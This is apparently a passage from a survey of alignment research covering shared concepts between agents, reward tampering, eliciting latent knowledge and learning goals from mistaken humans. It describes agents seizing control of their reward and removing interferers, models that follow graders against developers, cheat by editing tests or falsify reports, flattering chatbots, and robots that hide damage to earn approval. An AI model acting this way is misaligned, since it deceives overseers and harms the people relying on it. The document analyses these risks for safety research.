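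| Each word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic in a notebook for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic in a notebook for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second system always reaches the minimum, which makes it a *perfect condensation*. Its shared notebook contains the topic. The topic is also a natural latent of the three words, because each word alone is enough to identify the topic and the words are independent given the topic.

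Eisenstat proved that in any two perfect condensations of the same questions, the notebooks that carry at least a given set of tags contain the same information. The two condensations may still divide that information differently between general and specialized notebooks. In *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. They also show how to turn any natural latent into a condensation with at most twice the error.

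| | Natural latents | Perfect condensation |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents must share | Parts of the observations and their distribution | A list of questions and the distribution of answers |
| What reveals a concept | Each part on its own | The answer to any one question it bears on |
| What the other agent may use | Any latent that explains how the parts are related | Only another perfect condensation |
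| What corresponds | The latent as a whole | Each concept together with the more general ones above it |

Condensation therefore covers more concepts, but the other agent's model must also be well organized. A robot that stored everything as raw photographs could satisfy mediation but would retrieve information inefficiently.

Condensation allows a notebook with a single tag, but this doesn't help with private facts. In a perfect condensation, all the notebooks tagged with a question together contain exactly the answer to it, so the owner's promise would have a match in the robot's notebooks only if the promise was already among the questions the owner and robot shared.

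Some sets of questions have no perfect condensation. Suppose someone flips two fair coins, and the questions are how each coin landed and whether they match. Any two of these answers are independent, so a shared notebook would contain something irrelevant to at least one of the questions sharing it. But three separate notebooks would contain three bits, when two are enough to answer all three questions. Demski adds that the theory doesn't account for computation, so a short notebook is rated as efficient even if it takes years to decode.

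*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) aims to find looser conditions that fit realistic cases. For example, a description of a visual scene may have one variable for the approximate shape of a tree and others for its branches. If a branch is nearly as large as the tree, the existing conditions can't cleanly separate the two. Eisenstat also considers two people who describe the same randomly drifting quantity by its values at different sets of times. Their variables don't match one to one, but a few of one person's variables largely determine each of the other's. A human concept might similarly correspond to a small group of variables in an AI's model, which would often be enough to state a goal.

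Empirical work on condensation has barely begun. Kirchner computed the score for features taken from small language models. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, one standard method of extracting features got 86 per cent of the way to the ideal score. Kirchner did not test the theory's central claim that two well-scoring representations agree.

### Evidence from separately trained networks

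Other researchers have directly compared the internal activity of separately trained networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent data more similarly as they grow and improve. They expected this to hold across architectures, and even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text, because all the networks would be approaching the same statistical model of reality. Huh's team tested whether different networks place similar items close together, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the networks would be converging to.

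Much of the debate concerns two measures of similarity between networks. *Neighbour overlap* is the share of an item's nearest neighbours in one network that are also its nearest neighbours in another. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities among items and ranges from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected both measures for chance similarity. After the correction, neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but the growth in CKA largely disappeared. This suggested that networks converge only on which items are close to each other.

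*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the correction itself can remove the growth in CKA. The score is the best match among many pairs of layers, and correcting such a maximum can erase a real trend. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on the overall arrangement, but there is better evidence that they converge on which items are neighbours. That result gives an owner limited help, because a whole vase and a cracked one could be close neighbours in every network.

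The strongest evidence against deep convergence comes from untrained networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity (CKA) of 0.612. For networks with random parameters, the average was 0.864. Much of the similarity may therefore come from the models' shared architecture, which people don't have. These averages call for some caution because the similarity depended heavily on depth. It was 0 at the input layer, 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep ones.

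*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) examined how particular concepts cluster in four language models. Concepts from the same topic clustered reliably in three of the models, but synonyms with very different wording did so only in Mistral. The paper suggests that most of the models had learned which words tend to occur together more than what the words mean. If an owner says "keep the heirloom intact" one day and "don't break the vase" the next, the agent has to recognize that the two requests mean the same thing, not just that they share a topic.

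Ziyin and Chuang prove one case of complete convergence, in deep linear networks, a simplified type that mathematicians can analyse exactly. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible error don't share a representation, but stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, leads networks of different sizes, trained on different data, to the same representation up to a rotation. The match therefore depends on how the networks learn and not just on how well they perform, unlike the convergence through shared tasks that Nayebi describes. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the training procedure and objective determine which similarities recur reliably from one training run to the next. Ziyin and Chuang's proof also suggests at least six ways the match can fail.

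Most of this evidence concerns networks trained on text and pictures that people made. Some of the convergence could therefore come from human choices about what to write down or photograph, and those choices would make it easier to translate concepts between people and language models. This evidence is much less informative about a robot that learns from its own sensors. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that hardly anyone has tested the hypothesis on models that predict the results of actions.

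## Models that fit the same evidence but disagree about the goal

Even if an AI and a person share all their concepts, the AI's evidence may fit more than one model. Lu and colleagues constructed wrong models that explain an agent's behaviour to an observer. An agent's own model can also be wrong and still fit everything the agent has observed. Making the model more accurate on that evidence won't help the person the agent works for, because it already predicts the evidence as well as the right model would.

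### Beliefs about actions never taken

Suppose a robot shares its owner's goal and knows exactly what the fast method does, but believes the slow method leaves a room clean with probability 0.3 when the true probability is 0.8. In a room with a vase, it values the fast method at 0.4 and the slow one at 0.3, so it uses the fast one. In a room without a vase, the fast method is the right choice anyway. The robot therefore never uses the slow method and never discovers its mistake. All its forecasts about its own actions come true, yet it loses 0.4 in every room with a vase.

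Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* as a situation where each player in a game chooses the best strategy given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while everyone follows their strategy. The beliefs may be wrong about anything else.

Whether an error lasts depends on its direction, as Fudenberg and Levine (2009) explain in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. A robot that overrated the slow method at 0.95 would use it and soon learn the true figure, but a robot that underrates a method never tries it and so never corrects the error.

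A patient agent has more reason to experiment, but patience isn't always enough. Fudenberg and Levine simulated a choice between a familiar action, worth as much as a 50 per cent chance of success, and a new action that is better than the agent expects. The last column shows the agent's gain as a share of what it would have gained if it had known the truth from the start.

| Expected success rate | True success rate | Discount factor | Share of possible gain |
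|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.9 | 51% |
| 40% | 95% | 0.9 | 97% |
| 25% | 75% | 0.9 | 0% |

In the last row, the agent's prior carried only as much weight as four observations, so a few trials would have changed its belief, but it never ran any.

Small experiments can also mislead. In another example, two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Whenever one country stops, the investors move to the other, so the recorded benefit is 0 without monopolies and averages 3.3 with them. If both countries stopped at once, each would get a benefit of 4.

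These errors can be large in practice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it. According to Fudenberg and Levine, responders in laboratory experiments knowingly gave up money by rejecting ungenerous offers, and proposers lost three to five times as much because they didn't know how people would respond to other offers.

A false belief can harm someone else even if it doesn't make the agent worse at its own goal. A cleaning robot might believe that its slow method works 30 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80. If the robot is scored only on dirt, it should use the fast method either way, so its makers have no reason to correct the error. But if the owner then uses the robot's model to plan for unbroken vases, the plan will use the fast method in rooms with a vase, even if the model predicts breakages perfectly.

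### When the agent can't represent the truth

Experiments help only if the agent can represent what they reveal. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study agents that choose among a fixed set of models, which may not include the true one. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, the agent's behaviour is optimal according to its beliefs, and it believes only in the models that best fit the data its behaviour produces. For a single agent without private signals, the best-fitting models minimize

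$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\,D\big(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is how often the agent takes action $x$, $Q$ gives the true probabilities of the results, $Q_\theta$ gives those of model $\theta$, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An action that the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so the fit puts no direct limit on beliefs about it. If the set does include the true model, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming.

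*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots that flatter their users. Suppose users approve of flattery 60 per cent of the time and of honesty 80 per cent of the time, but the chatbot can only consider models in which the two rates add up to 100 per cent. If it always flatters, it learns the 60 per cent rate, infers that honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, and keeps flattering. If it is always honest, it infers that flattery would win approval only 20 per cent of the time, and stays honest. Both habits are stable, even though honesty wins approval more often.

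Occasional experiments with honesty wouldn't stop the chatbot from flattering users. If it were honest in a tenth of its replies, the best-fitting approval rate for flattery would be $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. Because the chatbot assumes the two rates sum to 1, it would put the rate for honesty at 0.44, even though the rate in its records was 0.8. In this model, flattery is ruled out as a lasting habit if and only if honesty wins approval more than half the time and flattery less than half.

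Whether language models hold such a rigid belief is uncertain. Xu and colleagues report that six model families behaved as predicted, but other causes could produce similar behaviour.

A wrong model can also be harmless. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker wrongly believes that the marginal tax rate, the rate on extra income, is the same at every income. The worker still chooses the best amount of work, because that choice depends on the marginal rate at their current income, which they learn correctly from their own data. A worker who confuses the marginal rate with the average rate gets that number wrong and works too much if taxes are progressive.

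### Two readings of a reward

In the examples so far, the agent knew its goal. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to learn its goal from rewards. Suppose the owner inspects the house every evening and enters a score between 0 and 1 on a tablet, which sends the number to the robot as its reward. One model predicts that the reward will match the state of the house, and another predicts that it will match the number on the tablet. Their predictions agree as long as the owner enters honest scores and nobody else touches the tablet.

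They disagree about what would happen if the robot broke a vase and then entered a 1 itself. The robot would receive 1, which refutes the model that people wanted it to learn. No reward could refute the other model, because every reward arrives through the tablet. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward. Their argument rests on roughly these premises:

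1. The agent aims to maximize the reward it will receive, and learns from experience what determines it.
2. It is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses, so it considers both models.
3. Its prior doesn't strongly favour the model that people intend.
4. It plans rationally under uncertainty and experiments when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.
5. Testing the two models against each other is cheap.
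6. Some course of action would give it lasting control of the reward, and people couldn't reliably stop it.

The last premise explains why members of the team argued, in an article for The Decoder, that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. An agent trying to keep its reward at the maximum has a reason to remove anyone who might interfere.

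The premises about priors, exploration and planning depend on one another. Suppose honest work earns the robot 0.8 a day, and it gives the tablet model a probability of only 1 per cent. If that model is right, tampering raises its reward by 0.2 every day. If the intended model is right, one test costs the robot 0.01. Over $N$ days, the expected gain from a test is

$$0.01 \times 0.2N - 0.99 \times 0.01,$$

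which is positive if the robot plans at least five days ahead. If a failed test cost a whole day's reward, it would have to plan 397 days ahead. With a cheap test but a probability of one in a million, it would need to plan about 137 years ahead. A strong enough prior can therefore block the argument in practice, but somebody has to build it in, because the robot's experience can't supply it.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies and their concerns about them. One is *myopia*, which makes the agent care only about immediate reward. In the example, a robot that cares only about today would run the cheap test at a probability of 10 per cent but not at 1 per cent. Another is imitation learning, in which the agent copies people instead of maximizing reward. A third is risk aversion, which could lead the agent to refuse to tamper as long as it thought the intended model might be right.

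The most important reply is to the first premise. Training uses reward to adjust a network, but the resulting network needn't pursue reward. A robot rewarded for tidy rooms might come to have tidy rooms as its goal, or just follow habits that keep them tidy. It could correctly predict that tampering would produce a high number and still not aim to do it, much as a person can predict that a drug would feel wonderful and refuse to take it. The premise holds by definition for Cohen and colleagues' idealized agent, but it is an empirical claim about trained networks.

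Designers can also change what the agent maximizes. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend *current-RF optimization*, where the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting the function, since it would still judge the result by the current one. However, this alone wouldn't stop the robot from entering a false score, because a false score changes the function's input and not the function.

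### Whether trained models follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when studying models from the outside. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what its automated grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers used invented documents to change the models' beliefs.

Changing one belief at a time didn't work. In an early trial, they took a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and taught it that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. They therefore set two parties against each other and swapped their preferences in the second copy. If $R$ is the share of tasks in which a copy shows behaviour $f$, the measure is

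$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other party doesn't}) - R(\text{other party wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In the broken-promise test, the gap was 78 percentage points for the late version of o3 and 16 for the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

Most of the experiment concerned harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers took four versions of o3 from one training run and made 36 copies of each to cover every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's average influence grew during training relative to each of the other three. The influence of those three relative to one another changed little, which suggests that o3 hadn't simply become more responsive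 to everything it read.

They also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had taught them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In one style test, the average shift towards the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

This is good evidence that training can produce models that follow a grader against their developers' wishes, so the reply to Cohen and colleagues' first premise is not reassuring in general. But the evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but it did less well with a model trained to please users.

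Choosing the quotation marks that a grader rewards also does not show that a model would seize control of its reward. Versions of o3 came closer to doing so in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, where they looked for the grading program or read it in up to a third of cases.

### What a question asks

An owner who can't rely on the robot's behaviour could ask it whether the vase is whole. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explain why training a system to answer such questions may not work. Suppose developers train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these plans would tamper with the cameras, for example by having a robot break the vase and put a photograph of the intact vase in front of the lens. The model may represent the breakage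 internally, but the footage it predicts shows a whole vase.

The developers therefore train a *reporter*, which reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions. They hope for a *direct translator*, which reports what the prediction model represents as true. They might instead get a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people can judge the case correctly. When the photograph hides the breakage, the direct translator answers that the vase is broken, but the human simulator answers that it is whole.

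Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training favours neither reporter if the training answers are perfect. But if the owner overlooks a breakage in 20 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator matches 980 of the owner's answers and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for a conceivable situation in which training would still produce the human simulator.

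| Remedy | Reason for hope | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Let people use AI assistants to judge harder cases | People can detect more tampering | The reporter simulates the assisted people, who still miss some of what the prediction model knows |
| Penalize complicated reporters | A simulation of a person is complicated | The prediction model is so unlike a person's that translation is more complicated still |
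| Penalize reporters that need a lot of computation | The human simulator has to reason as a person would, while the direct translator can look up the answer | Translation also takes a lot of computation, and a rough simulation of a person is cheap |
| Reward answers that help another AI to make predictions | A human simulator leaves out useful facts | The reporter hides those facts in the wording of answers that still mislead people |

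These counterexamples show only that a remedy could fail. Rejecting a remedy for that reason is a demanding standard, but it is appropriate when nobody could check whether the remedy had worked.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model and observations. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most probable. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that gets the best possible training score under all changes to the environment is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that training may produce an evaluation simulator even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, assuming the training method does not favor any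 of the agents that perform optimally in training.

Real training methods favor some networks over others, such as those that are easy to reach by small adjustments, so the theorem leaves open the possibility that one of these methods reliably produces honest agents. It does rule out a guarantee of honesty based on the agent's answers alone. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. The problem would therefore remain even if somebody had completely solved the translation problem.

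Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, and none of the work they cite provides a guaranteed one. Much of the practical research looks inside the network. According to EleutherAI's project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the usual approach is to ask a model what it thinks, but this isn't guaranteed to recover what the model knows. Mallen and colleagues (2024) built "quirky" language models with hidden knowledge to test methods of extracting it. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed *activation oracles*, language models that explain another model's internal activity in words. But an oracle that learns from answers people can check is itself a reporter, so it could learn to give plausible explanations instead of true ones.

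A 2025 post by David Matolcsi discusses one obstacle to ARC's research programme, the difficulty of estimating very low probabilities. These estimates matter because successful tampering may be too rare to appear in any sample of ordinary cases.

### What would tell the models apart

A false belief about the slow method is the easiest to correct, because someone can try the method. If the method left eight out of ten rooms clean, that result would be about 200 times as likely with a success rate of 0.8 as with a rate of 0.3. The trials could take place in rooms without vases, where the owner would lose only 0.1 on average per trial. The flattering chatbot needs a wider set of models. If it could estimate the two approval rates separately, even a few honest replies would start to correct its belief.

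More rewards can't favour the model that people intend over the tablet model, so the designers have to supply an assumption. They could give the intended model a high prior probability, or define the goal over the robot's model of the house, as Hibbard proposed. The second option requires them to identify the house in the robot's model. To find out which reading a trained system follows, developers can test it where the readings conflict, as Højmark and colleagues did. Evidence from inside the system may help too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

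A later check can sometimes distinguish the reporters. If the owner tries to pick up the vase the next morning, the photograph no longer fools them, and developers can train on the corrected answer. This rules out a reporter that simulates someone watching the footage, but not one that predicts what the owner will believe after every future check. Only evidence about how the reporter produces its answers could distinguish that one from a direct translator. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* suggests that people could give feedback on a system's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour. To use such feedback here, they would need to know what honest translation looks like inside a network, which they can't learn from the answers.

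## Learning goals from people who model the world differently

A robot could work out its owner's goal from what the owner does, asks for and approves of, without the owner having to write it down. Researchers studying this approach first assumed that the person and the robot understand the world in the same way. Later work deals with people who misjudge what an action will do, what the robot can do, or what the robot has just done.

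### One world for two players

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Usually, a robot watches an expert and assumes the expert acts optimally. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$ and updates it by watching the human. If it learns that its owner likes coffee in the morning, it makes coffee for the owner and doesn't start to want coffee itself.

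Since both players gain when the robot learns, the human has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips. Seeing this, a robot that initially treated all values of $\theta$ as equally likely would estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.04 but can signal a nearly even preference, so that the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

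The game has one set of states and one transition function for both players, who also see the current state and each other's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on this structure to prove that the pair can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. But the game cannot represent an owner who is wrong about what an action does.

Suppose the owner picks a cleaning method for each room before the robot's first day, and chooses the fast method everywhere in the belief that it never breaks vases. The robot knows that the risk is 0.5. If a broken vase costs the owner $w$, and the robot assumes that the owner knows the risk too, it will infer that the fast method is at least as good as the slow one in a room with a vase:

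$$0.9 - 0.5w \ge 0.8, \quad\text{so}\quad w \le 0.2.$$

The true value of $w$ is 1. Given what the owner believed, they would have chosen the fast method for any $w$, so the choice contained no information about how much the vase matters to them.

### Goals and planning errors

A robot might try to infer the owner's mistakes along with the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly still knows only that $p(R) = \pi$. For any $R$ at all, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. An owner who always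 chooses the fast method fits each of these descriptions:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Clean rooms and whole vases | Plans well, but believes that vases never break |
| Clean rooms only | Plans well and knows the risk |
| Dirty rooms | Always picks the worst action for its goal |
| None | Uses the fast method whatever the goal |

Ordinary ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less troublesome. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and watching an optimal person in enough different environments resolves most of the other ambiguities. More observation doesn't necessarily resolve the ambiguity in the table. As with a robot, an owner's reaction to a breakage could distinguish the first two rows, but only if we assume that people learn from what they see and act on it.

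Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such problems, makes matters worse. Any full description of a goal and a planner has to contain enough information to generate the person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. The explanation in the last row of the table is barely longer than that minimum, while a realistic account of somebody's biases is a good deal longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds very little length, so a preference for simplicity can't rule out that a person wants the exact opposite of what they seem to want. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language.

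An observer therefore needs *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about goals or planners that no observation could supply. People evidently share some, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The practical question is how much damage a slightly wrong assumption can do.

### Small errors about the person

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a small error about how a person models the world can make a robot badly misjudge that person's goals. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the robot is wrong about the transition probabilities with which the person plans, however small the error, in some cases it infers a reward function at a distance of about 0.5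 from the true one, which means that the two are nearly unrelated. The same holds for errors about the person's discount factor. An error about how consistently the person picks the better action is harmless under a standard model of noisy choice.

A tiny error can matter this much if, for example, the owner has a bizarre extra goal that adds 100 whenever the fast method breaks a vase and subtracts 100 whenever it doesn't. At a risk of 0.5, the gains and losses average zero and have no effect on behaviour. If the owner puts the risk at 0.49, they average $-2$, and the owner will do almost anything to avoid the fast method. A robot that assumes a risk of 0.5 will attribute this avoidance to something else, such as an extreme attachment to vases.

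Few owners have goals like that. If the robot considers only goals of the form "1 for a clean room, minus $w$ for a broken vase", the same error of 0.01 moves the limit on $w$ from 0.2 to 0.204. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their worst cases, if the set still contains the true reward. Their theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee but don't show that typical errors are large. In the vase example, the robot inferred a badly wrong goal because the owner's estimate of the risk was off by 0.5.

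A robot can also mistake what people are judging. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines what happens when people rate a situation by what it is likely to lead to, but the learning method treats the rating as a reward for the situation itself. An owner might approve when a robot fetches a dustpan, because clean floors usually follow, and the robot might then learn to collect dustpans as a goal in itself. The paper proves that the standard method produces severe misalignment in a simple example, and that even slightly confusing means with ends can be enough.

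### Inferring what a person has noticed

Some mistakes are predictable enough for a robot to model. Rane and colleagues, whose argument that values depend on concepts came up earlier, work with *construals*, the simplified versions of a task that people plan with. Somebody standing in a bike lane may not want a bicycle to hit them. They may just not have noticed the lane. If $T$ is the true transition function and $\tilde T$ the person's construal of it, a learner that sees the behaviour $\zeta$ should infer goal and construal together:

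$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\, P(R, \tilde T).$$

The paper also bounds what a learner can lose by assuming that people plan with $T$. With rewards between $-1$ and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, the difference in return between the policies learned with and without construals is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\big\|T(\cdot\mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1 .$$

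If $\gamma = 0.9$ and a person misjudges a single probability by 0.05, the bound already allows a difference of 9, though no return can exceed 10. The bound shrinks to zero as the person's errors do, unlike Skalse and Abate's distance, because it concerns performance on the task at hand and not the ranking of every possible policy.

Rane and colleagues tested the method in three small mazes with a pink and a yellow goal. Some blocks had gaps that a simulated walker could pass through but might not have noticed. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but ignored the gaps, and could reach pink in only one of the three mazes. A learner that inferred only rewards confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow, while the learner that also inferred construals got the preference right.

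The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70 per cent correctly identified the walker's preference, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the reward-only learner's, though four cases are very few for comparing correlations. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the gaps and would always go to their preferred colour if they thought they could reach it. So the experiment shows that people can make this inference when they know what a walker may have missed. The joint learner had the same advantage, since the researchers gave it a short list of construals and assumed that walkers planned well within them. Those are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann require. In a real house, there are far more things an owner might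 have overlooked.

People also learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error assume that a person's policy stays fixed. An owner who switched from the fast method to the slow one after the first vase broke has learned that the fast method is risky, but cares about vases as much as before. A robot that treats the two periods as one fixed policy would infer that the owner cares only moderately about vases.

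### Instructions for an imagined robot

Users can be wrong about the robot as well as about the house. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example of the user who wants tea from good leaves, the user also explains how to get them, by fetching a ladder and climbing to the shelf. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can simulate the plan in the user's model to find the final state the user expects, which includes tea made with good leaves and a ladder that the robot has used. The true goal must be some part of that state.

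To find out which part, the robot asks about one fact at a time. Asking "is that everything?" would not work, because people leave out whatever they can't imagine going differently. People who ask for tea don't mention water, for example, but most would object if the robot asked whether it could leave the water out. The robot starts with facts that would explain the effort in the user's plan, and stops once it has a plan that satisfies every goal the user might still have. In the tea example, this took an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible 8. In 13 of 25 standard planning problems, it took none, because the robot could bring about everything the user expected. In problems about stacking blocks, the robot asked almost every possible question. All the users were simulated, and the robot knew exactly what they believed about it.

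*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to tasks with rewards and random outcomes. In one example, an agent faces two switches, one leading to a safe final state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor mixes up which is which. Any reward function the supervisor considers correct makes the agent press the unsafe switch, so no "true" reward function works in both models. The supervisor's *expectation* does carry over, and the paper represents it as limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as never visiting the unsafe one.

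The example depends on attaching rewards to pressing the switches, because the agent can't act, and so can't receive rewards, once it reaches a final state. A reward for being in the safe state would make the agent press the right switch whatever the supervisor believed about the wiring. Both versions support stating goals in terms of outcomes, because people are less likely to be confused about outcomes than about the means of achieving them. But that requires the person and the agent to have the same states, or at least a map from the agent's states to the person's. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) continues this line of work.

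### Feedback on what people believe happened

Most current language models learn from human feedback on their behaviour, but people can only judge what they think they saw. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting such approval as a judgment of what the evaluators believed had happened.

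Their theory starts from *features*, the properties of an episode that a person cares about. The person's ontology, in their sense, is a function $\lambda$ that gives the true strength $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ of each feature $\omega$ in an episode $\xi$. The person sees only an observation $o$, such as a photograph, and forms a belief $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ about each feature's strength. Each feature has a weight $R_\omega$. The true value of the episode and the score that the person gives are both weighted sums:

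$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega .$$

If the robot knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, it can look for weights that reproduce the scores and use them to compute true values. This fails if two sets of weights give the same scores but different values. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the linear map from weights to scores, $\Lambda$ the map from weights to true values, and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of weights that the robot considers possible. The *ambiguity* that remains after all the feedback is

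$$\Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V}),$$

which takes every possible change of weights that leaves all the scores as they were, and gives its effect on the true values. A model of the person is *complete* if this effect is always zero. It is enough that every feature vector that can really occur is a weighted sum of vectors that the person sometimes believes in.

In the vase example there are two features, "clean" and "vase broken", with true weights 1 and $-1$. The owner scores photographs of rooms:

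| Photograph | True features | What the owner believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty room, vase whole | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean room, vase whole | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Clean room, broken pieces out of sight | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Clean room, broken pieces on the floor | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

In the first three photographs, the owner never believes that a vase is broken, so the belief vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 0). From these photographs alone, the robot can infer that the weight on cleanliness is 1, but the weight on breakage could be $-1$, 0 or $+1$ because it never affects a score. The last photograph adds the equation $1 + R_{\text{broken}} = 0$, so the weight on breakage must be $-1$. The robot can learn both weights even though the owner misreads the third photograph, as long as it knows about the misreading.

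Prior knowledge can sometimes replace the missing photograph. If the robot already knew that the owner dislikes a breakage exactly as much as they like a clean room, the first two photographs would be enough.

### How hidden damage earns a reward

A learner that ignores the owner's beliefs matches each score with what really happened. From the first three photographs it concludes that $1 + R_{\text{broken}} = 1$, so breakages carry no penalty. A learner that models the owner's beliefs would at least recognize that it has no information about breakages.

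The fourth photograph only partly corrects the learner that ignores beliefs. The learner now has two episodes with the same true features but different scores, and it will average the scores. If nine breakages in ten are out of sight, the estimated penalty for a breakage is 0.1. The fast method in a room with a vase then has an estimated value of $0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.85$, so the robot prefers it to the slow method at 0.8.

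A more powerful learner would fit the scores better by learning that they depend on whether the pieces are visible. In a room with a vase, its learned reward for the fast method is 0.4 if the pieces stay on the floor and 0.9 if the robot sweeps them under the sofa. Its learned reward for the slow method is 0.8. Training on this reward therefore produces a robot that breaks vases and hides the pieces. The owner gives it high scores but really gets 0.4. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't help, because the learned reward already predicts the scores perfectly. Lang and Forré give a parallel case in which an evaluator of computer code overlooks a security flaw, and the scores are consistent with a reward for such flaws.

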